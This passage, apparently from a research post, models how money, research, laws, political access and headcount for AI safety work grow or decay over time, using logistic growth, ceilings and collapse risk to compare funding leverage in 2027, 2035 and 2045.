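Estimates of how fast money grows mostly cover the whole effective altruism community. Taylor and MacAskill's range of 10 to 25% a year is based on figures from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which are cited in the footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. Todd estimated that the number of people grew by 10 to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Committed money rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. The footnote gives this growth as 37% a year, or 24% without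 $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Those percentages don't quite match the dates. Over six years, the same amounts give 29% with FTX and 20% without it. The published rates are about right for five years of growth.

Cook and Corlouer (2022) give a second estimate in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which models how fast funders should spend. To choose a growth rate, they compared $10 billion in 2015 with $32.3 billion in mid-2022 and reported growth of 21% a year. But those amounts give 17 or 18%, depending on when in 2015 the period starts.

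Of the $32.3 billion, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had $8.2 billion, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had $17 billion, and the remaining $7.1 billion came from other sources. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, and Bankman-Fried's fortune was gone. Without his $17 billion, the total is $15.3 billion and growth since 2015 is about 6% a year.

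| Endpoints | Rate as published | Rate from the endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10bn in 2015 to $46bn in 2021 | 37% | 29% |
| The same without FTX, ending at $29.5bn | 24% | 20% |
| $10bn in 2015 to $32.3bn in mid-2022 | 21% | 17–18% |
| The same without Bankman-Fried, ending at $15.3bn | none | about 6% |

The fall from 20% to 6% in the rows without FTX is due almost entirely to the drop in Moskovitz's fortune. Subtracting FTX and the other sources from the 2021 total leaves about $22 billion, which was essentially his fortune. By October 2022 it had dropped to $8.2 billion, after a sharp fall in technology shares. A growth rate calculated from two such years reflects the share prices of a few companies on two dates, and is almost no guide to how the value of a donated dollar had changed.

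Cook, who chose the model's inputs, acknowledged that they were rough and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, sometimes no more. He set current growth at 20% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 5% to 40%, and assumed that growth would fall over time to 8.5%. The interval includes every rate in the table, even the one after the loss of FTX.

The collapse also raised the value of everyone else's money. If all $32.3 billion had been available to the community, losing more than half of it would have made each remaining dollar about 2.1 times as valuable at k = 1.

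### Separating windfalls from compounding

A funder deciding whether to save needs to estimate the return on her savings. Cook and Corlouer put historical returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 8.5% a year. If her savings grow at that rate and safety researchers' pay rises by 3% a year, she can buy 5.3% more of their work each year she waits. The 3% is my assumption, and it could easily be too low because the field is short of senior people.

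Savings that grow at 5.3% almost keep up with a field whose money grows at 6%. If the field's money grows at 20%, a saved dollar has only about 0.35 times as much leverage in 2035 as in 2027 at k = 1, and k would have to be below 0.28 for saving to break even. Forethought points out that a funder can also spend on fundraising or recruitment, which might grow faster than shares. Cook and Corlouer make a similar point about promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and say it has supplied a large fraction of the community's capital. So some of the growth from new donors was compounding, because earlier effort had persuaded them to give, but it is hard to work out how much.

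Cook and Corlouer's model assumes that all growth is proportional to the money already there. They note that this poorly describes a period in which most growth comes from new, very rich donors. For example, a donor who gives a million dollars early cannot expect it to bring in a fortune like Bankman-Fried's $17 billion.

Money can also move into AI safety from other causes. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent $157 million of roughly $1.5 billion on AI, or about 10%. They assumed that about 15% of the whole community's money would go to AI safety. A funder who raises AI safety's share of her spending from 10% to 15% spends half as much again on it without getting richer, but she can't repeat that increase every year for two decades.

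In 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, but the field still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money. A change in its priorities could therefore alter G for money more than several years of investment returns would.

The next windfall may come from the AI companies. Some donors hold shares in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. In spring 2026, prediction market prices implied an 84% chance that Anthropic would list its shares by the end of March 2027. A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sell and donate. The rise in the share price is part of g for these donors. Their donations also count as growth in the field, so if k is above 0, they reduce the value of the contribution made by another funder who paid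 for a training course in 2026.

Even for the shareholders, past returns are a poor guide to growth over long timelines. Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to be most valuable if timelines are short. If AI takes longer, investors may lose confidence and prices may crash, or other companies may overtake the current leaders. Suppose a holding gains 40% by the end of 2027 if AI research is automated by then. Suppose also that if automation comes in 2035 instead, the holding loses half its value in a crash and otherwise earns 7% a year. One dollar becomes $1.40 in the first case and $0.92 in the second. A donor who wants her savings to be worth most on long timelines should probably hold fewer AI shares than the field's donors do now.

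### The favourable case

Giving What We Can is the best example of rapid growth from a small start. Crediting one founder with all of its 10,000 members gives a growth rate of 72% a year. Correcting for shared credit and for similar organisations that never took off would lower that rate.

Suppose only one member in ten gives because of that founder. This leaves 1,000 members and growth of 50% a year, which is still extraordinary. Suppose also that for every founder who did this well, 99 equally promising ones achieved nothing. The average founder then accounts for ten members after seventeen years, and growth is about 14.5% a year. Both fractions are guesses, but together they reduce the estimate from a rate no field could sustain for long to one well within the range Taylor and MacAskill give for the whole community.

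For AI safety the figure should be lower still, because Ord started the organisation to help people in the poorest countries and only part of its members' giving goes to reducing risks from AI. A founder starting something similar today should assume a rate much closer to 14.5% than to 72%, unless she has specific evidence that her project is better than most.

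## Estimating how fast research, organisations and access grow or decay

Funders can use market returns and headcounts to measure the growth of money and people. Nobody publishes similar figures for the other things a grant can leave behind, such as a research result, an organisation, a law or a contact in government. To estimate the growth rate, g, of these things, a funder has to guess how much each one helps to produce more of its kind and how fast it stops being useful. Cook and Corlouer give rough numbers for both guesses, for research and for influence over AI developers. From these, a reader can see what someone has to believe for research or influence to compound.

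### When research makes later research cheaper

Some results save later researchers work. Once a tool for inspecting a model's internals has been shared, later teams don't have to build their own. Once someone has split a vague problem into parts, several teams can work on it at once, even if they know little about each other's parts. Good results also attract talented people, but headcount growth already includes that gain, so adding it here would count it twice.

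Research can also take more effort as it accumulates. Newcomers have more to read before they can contribute, and progress may come to depend on a few hard problems that only a few people can solve.

Cook and Corlouer express the balance as one number, here called the spillover exponent, s. When the stock of existing research doubles, the same spending produces 2^s times as much new research, which is 1.4 times as much if s = 0.5 and 0.7 times as much if s = −0.5. They couldn't tell which effect was stronger, so they set s to zero, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.5 to 1.

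Their model implies a growth rate for a single result. Suppose new work adds a fraction a to the stock of research each year, a fraction λ of the stock goes out of date, and someone's extra project makes the stock 1% larger. The next year's new work is then about s% larger than it would have been, which adds s × a per cent of the stock, while λ of the extra 1% is lost. So the extra research grows at roughly

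g = s × a − λ

If new work adds 20% to the stock each year (an invented figure), the growth rates are:

| Spillover exponent s | 3% goes out of date each year | 15% goes out of date each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −13% | −25% |
| 0 | −3% | −15% |
| 0.5 | 7% | −5% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer set s = 0, so research doesn't compound. An early result still adds to the total, but it is worth a little less each year.

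Even a positive rate may not be enough for an early result to keep its leverage. With 3% going out of date, the whole stock grows at 17% a year. If crowding depends on that stock, s must be 1, the top of Cook and Corlouer's interval, when k = 1, and about 0.6 when k = 0.5.

Results that identify a problem are probably the best candidates for a high s. Forethought notes that some possibly important dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, have received thorough public analysis only in the last few years. Most later work on preventing such coups depends on someone having described them. Forethought also expects another decade or two of research to turn up much better ways to improve the future. That is a reason to expect a wiser world in 2045, but little of the improvement would be growth in the value of a paper written today.

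### How quickly research goes out of date

To estimate obsolescence, Cook and Corlouer asked what fraction of research on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived only in 2050. They guessed 1 to 30%. Spreading the loss over 38 years, they got a yearly loss of about 12% if 1% stayed useful and 3% if 30% did, and they used 3% in the model. But 2050 is only 28 years after 2022, so the same guesses imply yearly losses of about 15% and 4%.

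Their 3% decay rate is therefore slower than either end of their own guess. They might defend it by saying that some safety research doesn't concern language models and may stay useful for longer. At 3% a year, a result keeps 76% of its usefulness at the end of 2035 and 56% at the end of 2045, compared with 23% and 5% at 15% a year.

Safety research from 2017 offers a rough test of how well research keeps its value, because it is now nine years old and nine years remain until the end of 2035. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which clip came closer to what they wanted. They trained one model to predict the answers and a second to score well on those predictions. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. In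 2026 developers still train chat models on comparisons between pairs of answers, although AI systems now supply many of the comparisons and some newer algorithms don't need the separate prediction model. The robot experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but the central idea, first used on game-playing agents, also worked for language models.

Work on side effects aged much worse. Also in 2017, DeepMind released a set of tiny grid worlds for testing whether an agent behaves safely, including one where careless agents push a box into a corner and can't get it out. Over the next few years, researchers proposed penalties for that kind of damage. One was based on how many situations the agent could no longer reach after acting, which is easy to compute in a grid with a few dozen squares but very hard for a system that browses the web and runs code. The problem has become more practical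 since 2017, but leading developers don't appear to train their main models with such penalties.

If the first line of work has kept 90% of its usefulness and the second 5% (both guesses), the average after nine years is 48%, a loss of about 8% a year. This is within the corrected range of 4 to 15% and well above the 3% that Cook and Corlouer used. But two examples picked with hindsight can't establish an average. Training on human comparisons is an obvious example because it lasted, and most forgotten research is harder to think of, so the true average loss is probably higher.

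A constant rate is also misleading when some results last much longer than others. If half of all results lose 1% of their usefulness a year and the other half lose 30%, about 48% of the total remains after nine years and 41% after nineteen, because the faster-decaying half has lost almost all its usefulness by year nine. A single rate fitted to the first nine years would predict only 21% after nineteen. On long timelines, most of the surviving value therefore comes from a minority of durable results.

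In 2017, a funder would have had trouble telling which line of research would last, because both concerned agents that learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds. Their durability turned out to depend on how much each method assumed about the AI system. Comparing two outputs requires only that a person can judge them, while the penalty required a manageable list of situations that the agent might reach.

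Continued use also overstates what the early work achieved. Someone else would probably have trained models on human comparisons within a few years, so the head start from 2017 may have mostly disappeared by now, even though the method is widely used. Some critics think the method also sped up AI development by making chatbots commercially successful, which would make the early work less valuable.

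### How organisations outlast their founders

An organisation can grow after its founders leave if it has an income that doesn't depend on them and a way to replace its staff. Giving What We Can gained most of its members after Ord and MacAskill handed over its daily management. A law can provide an independent income by requiring someone else to pay for the work.

In Illinois, for example, the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect at the start of 2027, and its requirement for yearly independent audits begins at the start of 2028. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the audits will come too late. There would be eight rounds of audits by the end of 2035 and eighteen by the end of 2045.

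The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, shows how AI safety work could continue without donors, even if the law's campaigners all changed careers. It requires audits of companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must pay an auditor that has experience with technical experts in AI safety and no financial stake in the company. The state agency recovers its costs through fees on the same companies. From 2029, it must report every year and may recommend changes to the act.

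Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campaign took ten person-years, the law covers five companies, and each audit takes one person-year. The campaign would then have produced no audit work by the end of 2027, 40 person-years by the end of 2035 and 90 by the end of 2045. After nine years, that is four times the work put into the campaign, equivalent to growth of about 17% a year. After nineteen years it is nine times, equivalent to about 12% a year. The equivalent rate falls because the law produces the same amount of audit work each year, and its auditors don't create further laws.

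A year of an auditor's work may also be worth less than a year of a campaigner's. Much of the audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The law might also lose relevance without being repealed. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That should bring more companies under the law. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside it.

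### How pledges and laws lapse

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. A footnote allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy widened the footnote to let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026.

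Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the pledge: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to introduce the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund accept that a company pausing alone could fall behind less careful rivals, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

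The pledge went from one company to none, but other parts of the policy survived and spread. Anthropic kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and say these became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic can't take credit for all eleven, because governments also pressed for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. The frameworks may also weaken together. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments. A company can revise a voluntary policy quickly. Anthropic's version history lists three more revisions in the roughly three months between version 3.0 and 26 May 2026.

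Legislatures also revise their decisions, but more slowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Federal law could also override state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A year later, two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. In November 2026 one of them published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand. Whether the Illinois audits last until 2035 may depend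 more on that revision than on events in Illinois.

The European Union's rules probably have firmer support. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The engrossed Illinois bill limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which a large company could easily afford. Changing the AI Act also takes agreement between the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so a change of government in one country isn't enough to change the law. But the Commission has had these powers too briefly for anyone to know how firmly it will use them.

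None of these rules has existed long enough for anyone to measure a failure rate, so a funder has to assume one. If a law has a 5% chance each year of being repealed or losing its substance, it has a 63% chance of lasting until the end of 2035 and a 38% chance of lasting until the end of 2045. That risk reduces the Illinois campaign's expected audit work from 40 to 30 person-years through 2035, and from 90 to 54 through 2045. If the yearly chance is 10%, the law has a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2045. Even 10% looks too low for a pledge that a company can withdraw on its own.

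### How access to decision-makers fades

Cook and Corlouer expected influence over AI developers to fade much faster than research. They assumed a loss of 25% a year, which leaves half after 2.8 years, 11% after nine and 1% after nineteen. Their reasons were that the companies safety advocates know may become less important and that new companies may dilute the advocates' influence.

Their 90% confidence interval is very wide. At the slow end, influence decays at 15% a year, so about a quarter of today's influence remains after nine years, while at the fast end half disappears within twelve weeks.

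Influence can also attract more influence, because people who have earned trust get invited to meetings that others don't hear about. Cook and Corlouer gave this effect an exponent of 0.3, so doubling existing influence makes further spending on influence 1.23 times as productive. The formula for research also applies here, with s = 0.3 and λ = 25%. A contact made today then grows in value only if new influence adds more than 83% to the stock every year, which seems very unlikely to continue for long. On these numbers, a community has to keep replacing the access it loses.

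A community can do that for years, which makes the 25% hard to test. According to Forethought, the safety community's ties to the leading companies are still close enough that the companies listen to even unusual concerns, such as the possible sentience of AI systems. That could be because old contacts have lasted, but it could equally be because the companies kept hiring new people from the safety community while older relationships faded.

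Access would weaken further on longer timelines, because AI development is expected to shift towards governments and China. Forethought thinks the safety community would find government officials harder to reach than today's company leaders, even with extra years to build political connections.

A possible shift in the AGI lead from the United States to China would explain only a small part of a 25% yearly loss. MacAskill, in Forethought's appendix, puts the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95% on short timelines (2027), 80% on medium (2035) and 50% on long (2045). If a contact in the United States is useful only when the United States wins, its expected usefulness falls by 16% between 2027 and 2035 and by 47% between 2027 and 2045, which is 2 to 4% a year. The rest would have to come from government control, changes among the leading companies, and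 people leaving their posts. A rate of 25% may be reasonable for a personal contact at one company, but it looks too high for a broad network across companies and government.

Elections can undo political access even faster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Committee chairs will change as a result, and an advocate who spent two years getting to know the outgoing chairs will have to start again with their successors, though advocates with contacts in both parties lose less access.

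### How seniority grows

Many people in AI safety are early in their careers, and over nine or nineteen years some of them will move into posts whose holders the field now has to lobby. Forethought similarly argues that supporting a candidate for a state or junior national office is worth more on medium and long timelines, because she can use that office to reach a more influential one.

Suppose a 25-year-old joins a government AI agency at the end of 2026, her influence doubles every five years for as long as she keeps working on the problem, and 10% of people like her stop working on it each year. Her expected influence then grows by about 3% a year, reaching 1.35 times its 2026 level by the end of 2035 and 1.9 times by the end of 2045. If influence grew by less than 11% a year among those who stay, her expected influence would fall.

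Her career may also peak in a country where she has less influence over transformative AI. If she works in the United States and MacAskill's odds are right, the multipliers fall from 1.35 to about 1.1 and from 1.9 to about 1.0. On these assumptions, seniority can roughly offset a shift towards China but leaves little net growth.

The result depends heavily on age. The 25-year-old will be 44 at the end of 2045, with many of her most influential years ahead of her. A company executive who is 50 now will be 69, and his influence is probably greatest if transformative AI comes soon. Some of the influence anyone gains from a promotion also replaces that of another person, who would have held the post and might have made some of the same decisions.

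The table below shows only whether each stock's own growth is plausibly positive, which is not enough for higher leverage. If k = 1 and the field grows 25% a year, none of the growth rates estimated in this section would be high enough.

| Stock | How it reproduces | How it decays | Net growth over 9 years | Net growth over 19 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Tools, clearer problems and new concepts make later work cheaper | Methods stop fitting new AI systems, or others would have found them anyway | Plausible for widely used tools and concepts, unlikely for most results | Plausible for a few general ideas, very unlikely for methods tied to today's models |
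| Organisations and rules | Fees, legal duties and imitation bring in staff and money that the founders didn't supply | Closure, repeal, federal override, outdated thresholds, withdrawn pledges | Plausible for laws and organisations with secure income, unlikely for voluntary pledges | Plausible if the yearly chance of failure stays near 5%, doubtful at 10% |
| Access to decision-makers | Trust brings introductions, and junior people rise to senior posts | Staff turnover, elections, new leading companies, government control, a shift to China | Unlikely for existing contacts, plausible for people early in their careers | Very unlikely for existing contacts, around zero for young people if China may lead |

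## Testing how long the growth can last

The growth rates estimated so far come from periods of three to seventeen years. Using them in the 2045 scenario means assuming they will hold for another nineteen. If the whole field, which McAleese counted at 1,100 people in 2025, grew at a continuous rate of 25% (28% a year), it would have about 127,000 people after nineteen years. Employing them at $200,000 each (an invented figure) would cost $25 billion a year, more than a hundred times the cost of today's field. The field would probably run short of money, posts, mentors or suitable people well before then.

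### Growth toward a ceiling

The simplest model of growth that slows down is logistic growth. A small field grows at a rate G, but the rate falls as the field fills up and reaches zero at a ceiling, C. At half the ceiling, the field grows at half its original rate. If N₀ people work in the field today, the number after T years is

N(T) = N₀ × E / (1 + a(E − 1))

where E = e^(GT) is what one person would become under exponential growth, and a = N₀/C is today's size divided by the ceiling.

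An extra recruit today raises N₀, but she also raises a, because the field is now slightly closer to its ceiling. Differentiating N(T) with respect to N₀ combines the two effects. The number of extra people after T years because of one extra recruit is

E / (1 + a(E − 1))²

Suppose the field has 1,100 people at the end of 2026, a ceiling of 20,000 (chosen only for illustration) and a continuous growth rate of 25%. One extra recruit at the start would lead to about 1.2 extra people at the end of 2027 and 4.4 at the end of 2035. The number peaks at 4.8 after about eleven years, when the field reaches half its ceiling, and falls to 2.2 by the end of 2045. With exponential growth at the same rate, the figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045 would be 1.3, 9.5 and 116.

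The number falls because the recruit only brings forward growth that would have come anyway. At the start, the field adds about 260 people a year, so one more person puts it 1.4 days ahead of schedule. On any later date, the field is larger by 1.4 days' worth of growth at that date's pace. The field adds about 1,150 people a year at the end of 2035, but only about 560 at the end of 2045. Once it reaches its maximum size, being 1.4 days ahead no longer makes it larger.

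Crowding makes the late dates look worse. With exponential growth and a crowding exponent, k, of 1, a recruit whose line grew as fast as the field would have the same leverage at any date. With the ceiling, her leverage is 0.69 times its 2027 level in 2035 and 0.14 times in 2045. At k = 0.5, the figures are 1.57 and 0.49, so her leverage is highest in 2035 of the three dates, but only because crowding is weak.

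### How much depends on the ceiling

The next table shows the number of extra people for different ceilings, with the same starting size and growth rate.

| Ceiling | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 1.5 after 5 years |
| 20,000 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 after 11 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 23 | 23 after 18 years |
| None | 1.3 | 9.5 | 116 | None |

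The ceiling hardly affects the figure for 2027, but for 2045 the highest figure is almost 700 times the lowest. Any plausible error in today's headcount would produce a far smaller spread.

Headcounts can't yet show which row is right. With a ceiling of 20,000, the field would be only 6% smaller after three years than under exponential growth, and the available counts aren't accurate enough to detect that difference. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the curves for technical work already looked S-shaped. McAleese replied that they flattened because he had collected the data in September, before the year's last organisations had started. This probably explains only part of the flattening. His list has fifteen technical organisations founded in 2024 and five founded in 2025, or about seven at a full-year rate. But the list may undercount 2025, because new organisations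 are the easiest to miss.

Another comparison, however, is weak evidence that growth has held up. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical full-time equivalents for 2025, and he counted 620, but some of the surplus comes from organisations his older list had left out.

A ceiling is also hard to work out from first principles. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, imagined a population of about a billion whose attitudes to a movement follow a bell curve. If people join only when they are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average, the movement ends up with 72,000 members. If the threshold is 3.7, it gains another 35,000. No survey could measure attitudes that precisely, and the attitudes themselves may change.

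### Gains that fade and gains that last

Cotton-Barratt described four ways a movement's growth can end. The movement can reach saturation, when enough people are doing the work, or acceptance, when nearly everyone agrees with it. It can also collapse, or remain controversial, with most people aware of it but only some willing to take part. He expected most large movements to remain controversial.

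If the movement's final size is fixed, as in saturation and acceptance, recruitment only helps it reach that size sooner. He gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that grows by ten a day and will end at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day, which adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, or about 25 years of work per recruit. Each recruit would add about 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000, and about 2,500 years if it will reach ten million.

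These totals count all the work done before the movement reaches its final size, but transformative AI may arrive first. In the AI safety example with a ceiling of 20,000, one extra recruit adds 1.1 person-years of work by the end of 2027, 23 by the end of 2035 and 63 by the end of 2045. The total never exceeds 73. With k = 1, the recruit's leverage, measured relative to all the work the field has done by each date, is 3.4 times its 2027 level in 2035 and 2.0 times in 2045. Leverage is again highest at a middle date, though part of the gain comes from having more years in which to work.

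Cotton-Barratt warned that even a fixed ceiling doesn't guarantee these gains, because they depend on a recruit advancing the whole process, including public awareness. Persuading ten people who were already about to join advances it much less, and he suggested discounting such recruits by up to a factor of ten. The gains also shrink if outside events drive most of the growth.

A permanent source of public funding or a better reputation could instead raise the ceiling, letting the field settle at a larger size. The table compares recruiting eleven people today (1% of the field) with raising the ceiling by 1%, from 20,000 to 20,200 people.

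| Extra people because of | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven more recruits today | 14 | 49 | 24 |
| A ceiling 200 places higher | 0.2 | 23 | 150 |

The higher ceiling is almost useless if AI research is automated in 2027, but its effect keeps growing. Even at k = 1, it has 2.7 times as much leverage in 2045 as in 2035. Someone betting on long timelines therefore has more reason to raise the ceiling than to fill the field's places early. The new places matter more later because the field is then large enough to fill them. This isn't compounding, because the new places don't produce further places.

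Some actions speed up growth now but lower its ceiling. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a movement of 10,000 people is on course for a million and could gain 300 members through a controversial action that permanently alienates 1% of potential supporters. At the movement's present size, the action seems to gain 300 people and lose 100. But the movement eventually has 10,000 fewer people than it would have had. If one counts the twenty years after it stops growing, the action loses more than twice as much work as it adds. For an AI safety organisation, such an action might well be worthwhile if transformative AI arrives in 2027 but a mistake if it arrives in 2045.

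In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt said he had left out the cost of communication and coordination in large movements. Doubling a movement's size might produce much less than double the value, and for some problems the best community size may be quite small. If AI safety is such a problem, raising its ceiling is worth less than the table suggests.

### What happened to other fields and movements

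The closest thing to a measured growth history comes from science. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) counted the researchers who had published in six fields and fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology. In the model, researchers meet an idea, spend time learning to use it, then publish and teach others, and finally stop. The fitted learning period was 1.4 to 5 years, close to the delays assumed earlier for AI safety mentors.

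The six fields grew in different ways. The number of authors followed an S-shaped curve for prions (misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE) and for cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe). The number working on cosmological inflation, a theory of the universe's first moments, rose in nearly a straight line for more than twenty years. Research on H5N1 bird flu showed no sign of slowing. Quantum computing stayed small for over two decades, then grew rapidly from the mid-1990s, after theorists found algorithms that gave such computers a clear purpose.

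Outside events explain much of this. Prion research grew after the BSE scare and slowed when funding ran short. Fewer new authors took up cosmic strings after new measurements of the early universe favoured inflation. A cosmologist who trained students in the field in 1985 could not have prevented that decline by training more students.

Growth in these six fields was probably less smooth than the graphs suggest. The graphs show cumulative authors, which can level off but never fall, so a field could lose most of its active researchers without any visible drop. All six fields also became large enough to study, so we can't use them to estimate how often a field of 1,000 people shrinks.

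Ceilings have also proved hard to predict. Bettencourt and colleagues expected quantum computing to start levelling off within five to ten years, but governments and companies have since put billions of dollars into it, and the field has grown a great deal. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that a scientific system starts slowly, grows exponentially and then levels off, according to *Publication growth in science*. Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* recounts that he also thought science as a whole was already reaching saturation, although its exponential growth has continued.

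Formal forecasts do somewhat better over short periods. *Self-sustaining fields literature review*, a forum post based on about a week and a half of reading, describes one of the better methods for predicting which research topics will grow by at least 10% a year. Over three years, it made about one correct prediction for every three false alarms or missed cases. Forecasting beyond five years looked quite difficult, partly because topics merge and split until the original ones no longer exist. The post also cites a study in which discoveries or outside events such as government action contributed to about 60% of emerging topics. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traced the origins of more than 350 fields and also stresses new methods and tools rather than recruitment.

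Closer to AI safety, growth at Giving What We Can has already slowed. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that its membership had roughly doubled each year. Eleven more years of doubling would have multiplied membership by about 2,000, enough to reach today's roughly 10,000 members even if it had started with only five. If it had about 1,000 members in 2015, growth since then has averaged 23% a year. That is still fast, but extrapolating from the early years would have overestimated today's membership by a factor of about 200.

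The wider effective altruism community may have slowed even more. The figures behind Taylor and MacAskill's growth range end in 2021, before the collapse of FTX. *5 historical case studies for an EA in decline* (2025) assumes, without arguing for it, that the movement is levelling off and entering a decline. The post is therefore evidence only that some people inside the movement see it that way.

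Case studies of other movements exist, but nobody chose them in a way that would give a yearly failure rate. Sempere (2019), in *Why do social movements fail*, examined the Spanish Enlightenment, which he compares to effective altruism, and General Semantics, a twentieth-century movement he compares to the rationality community. He picked both because he thinks they failed. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked mainly at fields that philanthropists had deliberately tried to build. The eight cases listed in Open Philanthropy's *New report on early field growth* range from the conservative legal movement to cryonics. He concluded that obvious methods, such as paying for fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work.

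There is therefore no sound base rate for how long a movement like AI safety keeps growing. To get one, a researcher would have to list every movement that had reached a similar size by some date, including the forgotten ones, and follow them all. Even then, her estimate might be too imprecise to be much use. Suppose she observed 200 movement-years, such as ten movements over twenty years, and saw eight collapses. She would estimate a collapse rate of 4% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. A movement would have a 68% chance of lasting nineteen years if the rate were 2%, but only a 21% chance if it were 8%.

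### What could interrupt the growth

An AI downturn would reduce both funding and recruitment. If AI companies' valuations crashed, as Forethought thinks they might, many of the safety community's donors would become poorer just as fewer students wanted to work on AI risk. A change of priorities at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, would also affect many organisations in the same year.

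Another danger, Ord warns, is that people may dismiss safety advocates' ideas about AI risk if many years pass without the transformation those advocates spoke of. He expects some of this as soon as 2027. AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, reached a very large audience, and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction even though its writers meant it as an illustration. But AI could become much more powerful and disruptive by 2035 without being transformative, and that might make warnings about it more credible.

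Both dangers are greatest when transformative AI is far off, which is also when the compounding argument depends on growth continuing. A stall in AI progress is one of the main ways that timelines could turn out long, and predicted dates can pass uneventfully only if AI arrives later than predicted. The yearly chance of collapse should therefore be set higher in the 2045 scenario than in the 2027 scenario. An estimate based on the past decade, when AI advanced quickly, would be too low.

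A movement can also drift in its values, and a headcount wouldn't show this. Suppose the line of recruits from a grant grows by 15% a year, but each year 5% of its members move to questions with no bearing on transformative AI while still calling their work AI safety. By the end of 2045, the headcount would be fourteen for each original recruit, but only about five of those people would be working on the original problem.

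The next table returns to the early recruit in a field capped at 20,000 people, and adds a yearly chance that everything she led to disappears. If that chance is 3%, what she led to has a 56% chance of lasting until the end of 2045. At 5%, it has a 38% chance, the same as the laws discussed earlier.

| Yearly chance of collapse | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
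| None | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

At 5%, recruiting someone today adds fewer people in 2045 than in 2027. It still adds the most people at the middle date, though all of these figures have yet to be reduced for crowding.

A partial loss does less lasting damage if it comes early. If half the field disappeared at the end of 2031 and growth then resumed toward the same ceiling, the field would be 44% smaller than it would otherwise have been at the end of 2035, but only 13% smaller at the end of 2045. Early losses fade under logistic growth for the same reason that early gains do. They fade this way only if the ceiling stays the same, and a scandal that permanently put off potential recruits would lower it.

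### When these risks can be priced into the growth rate

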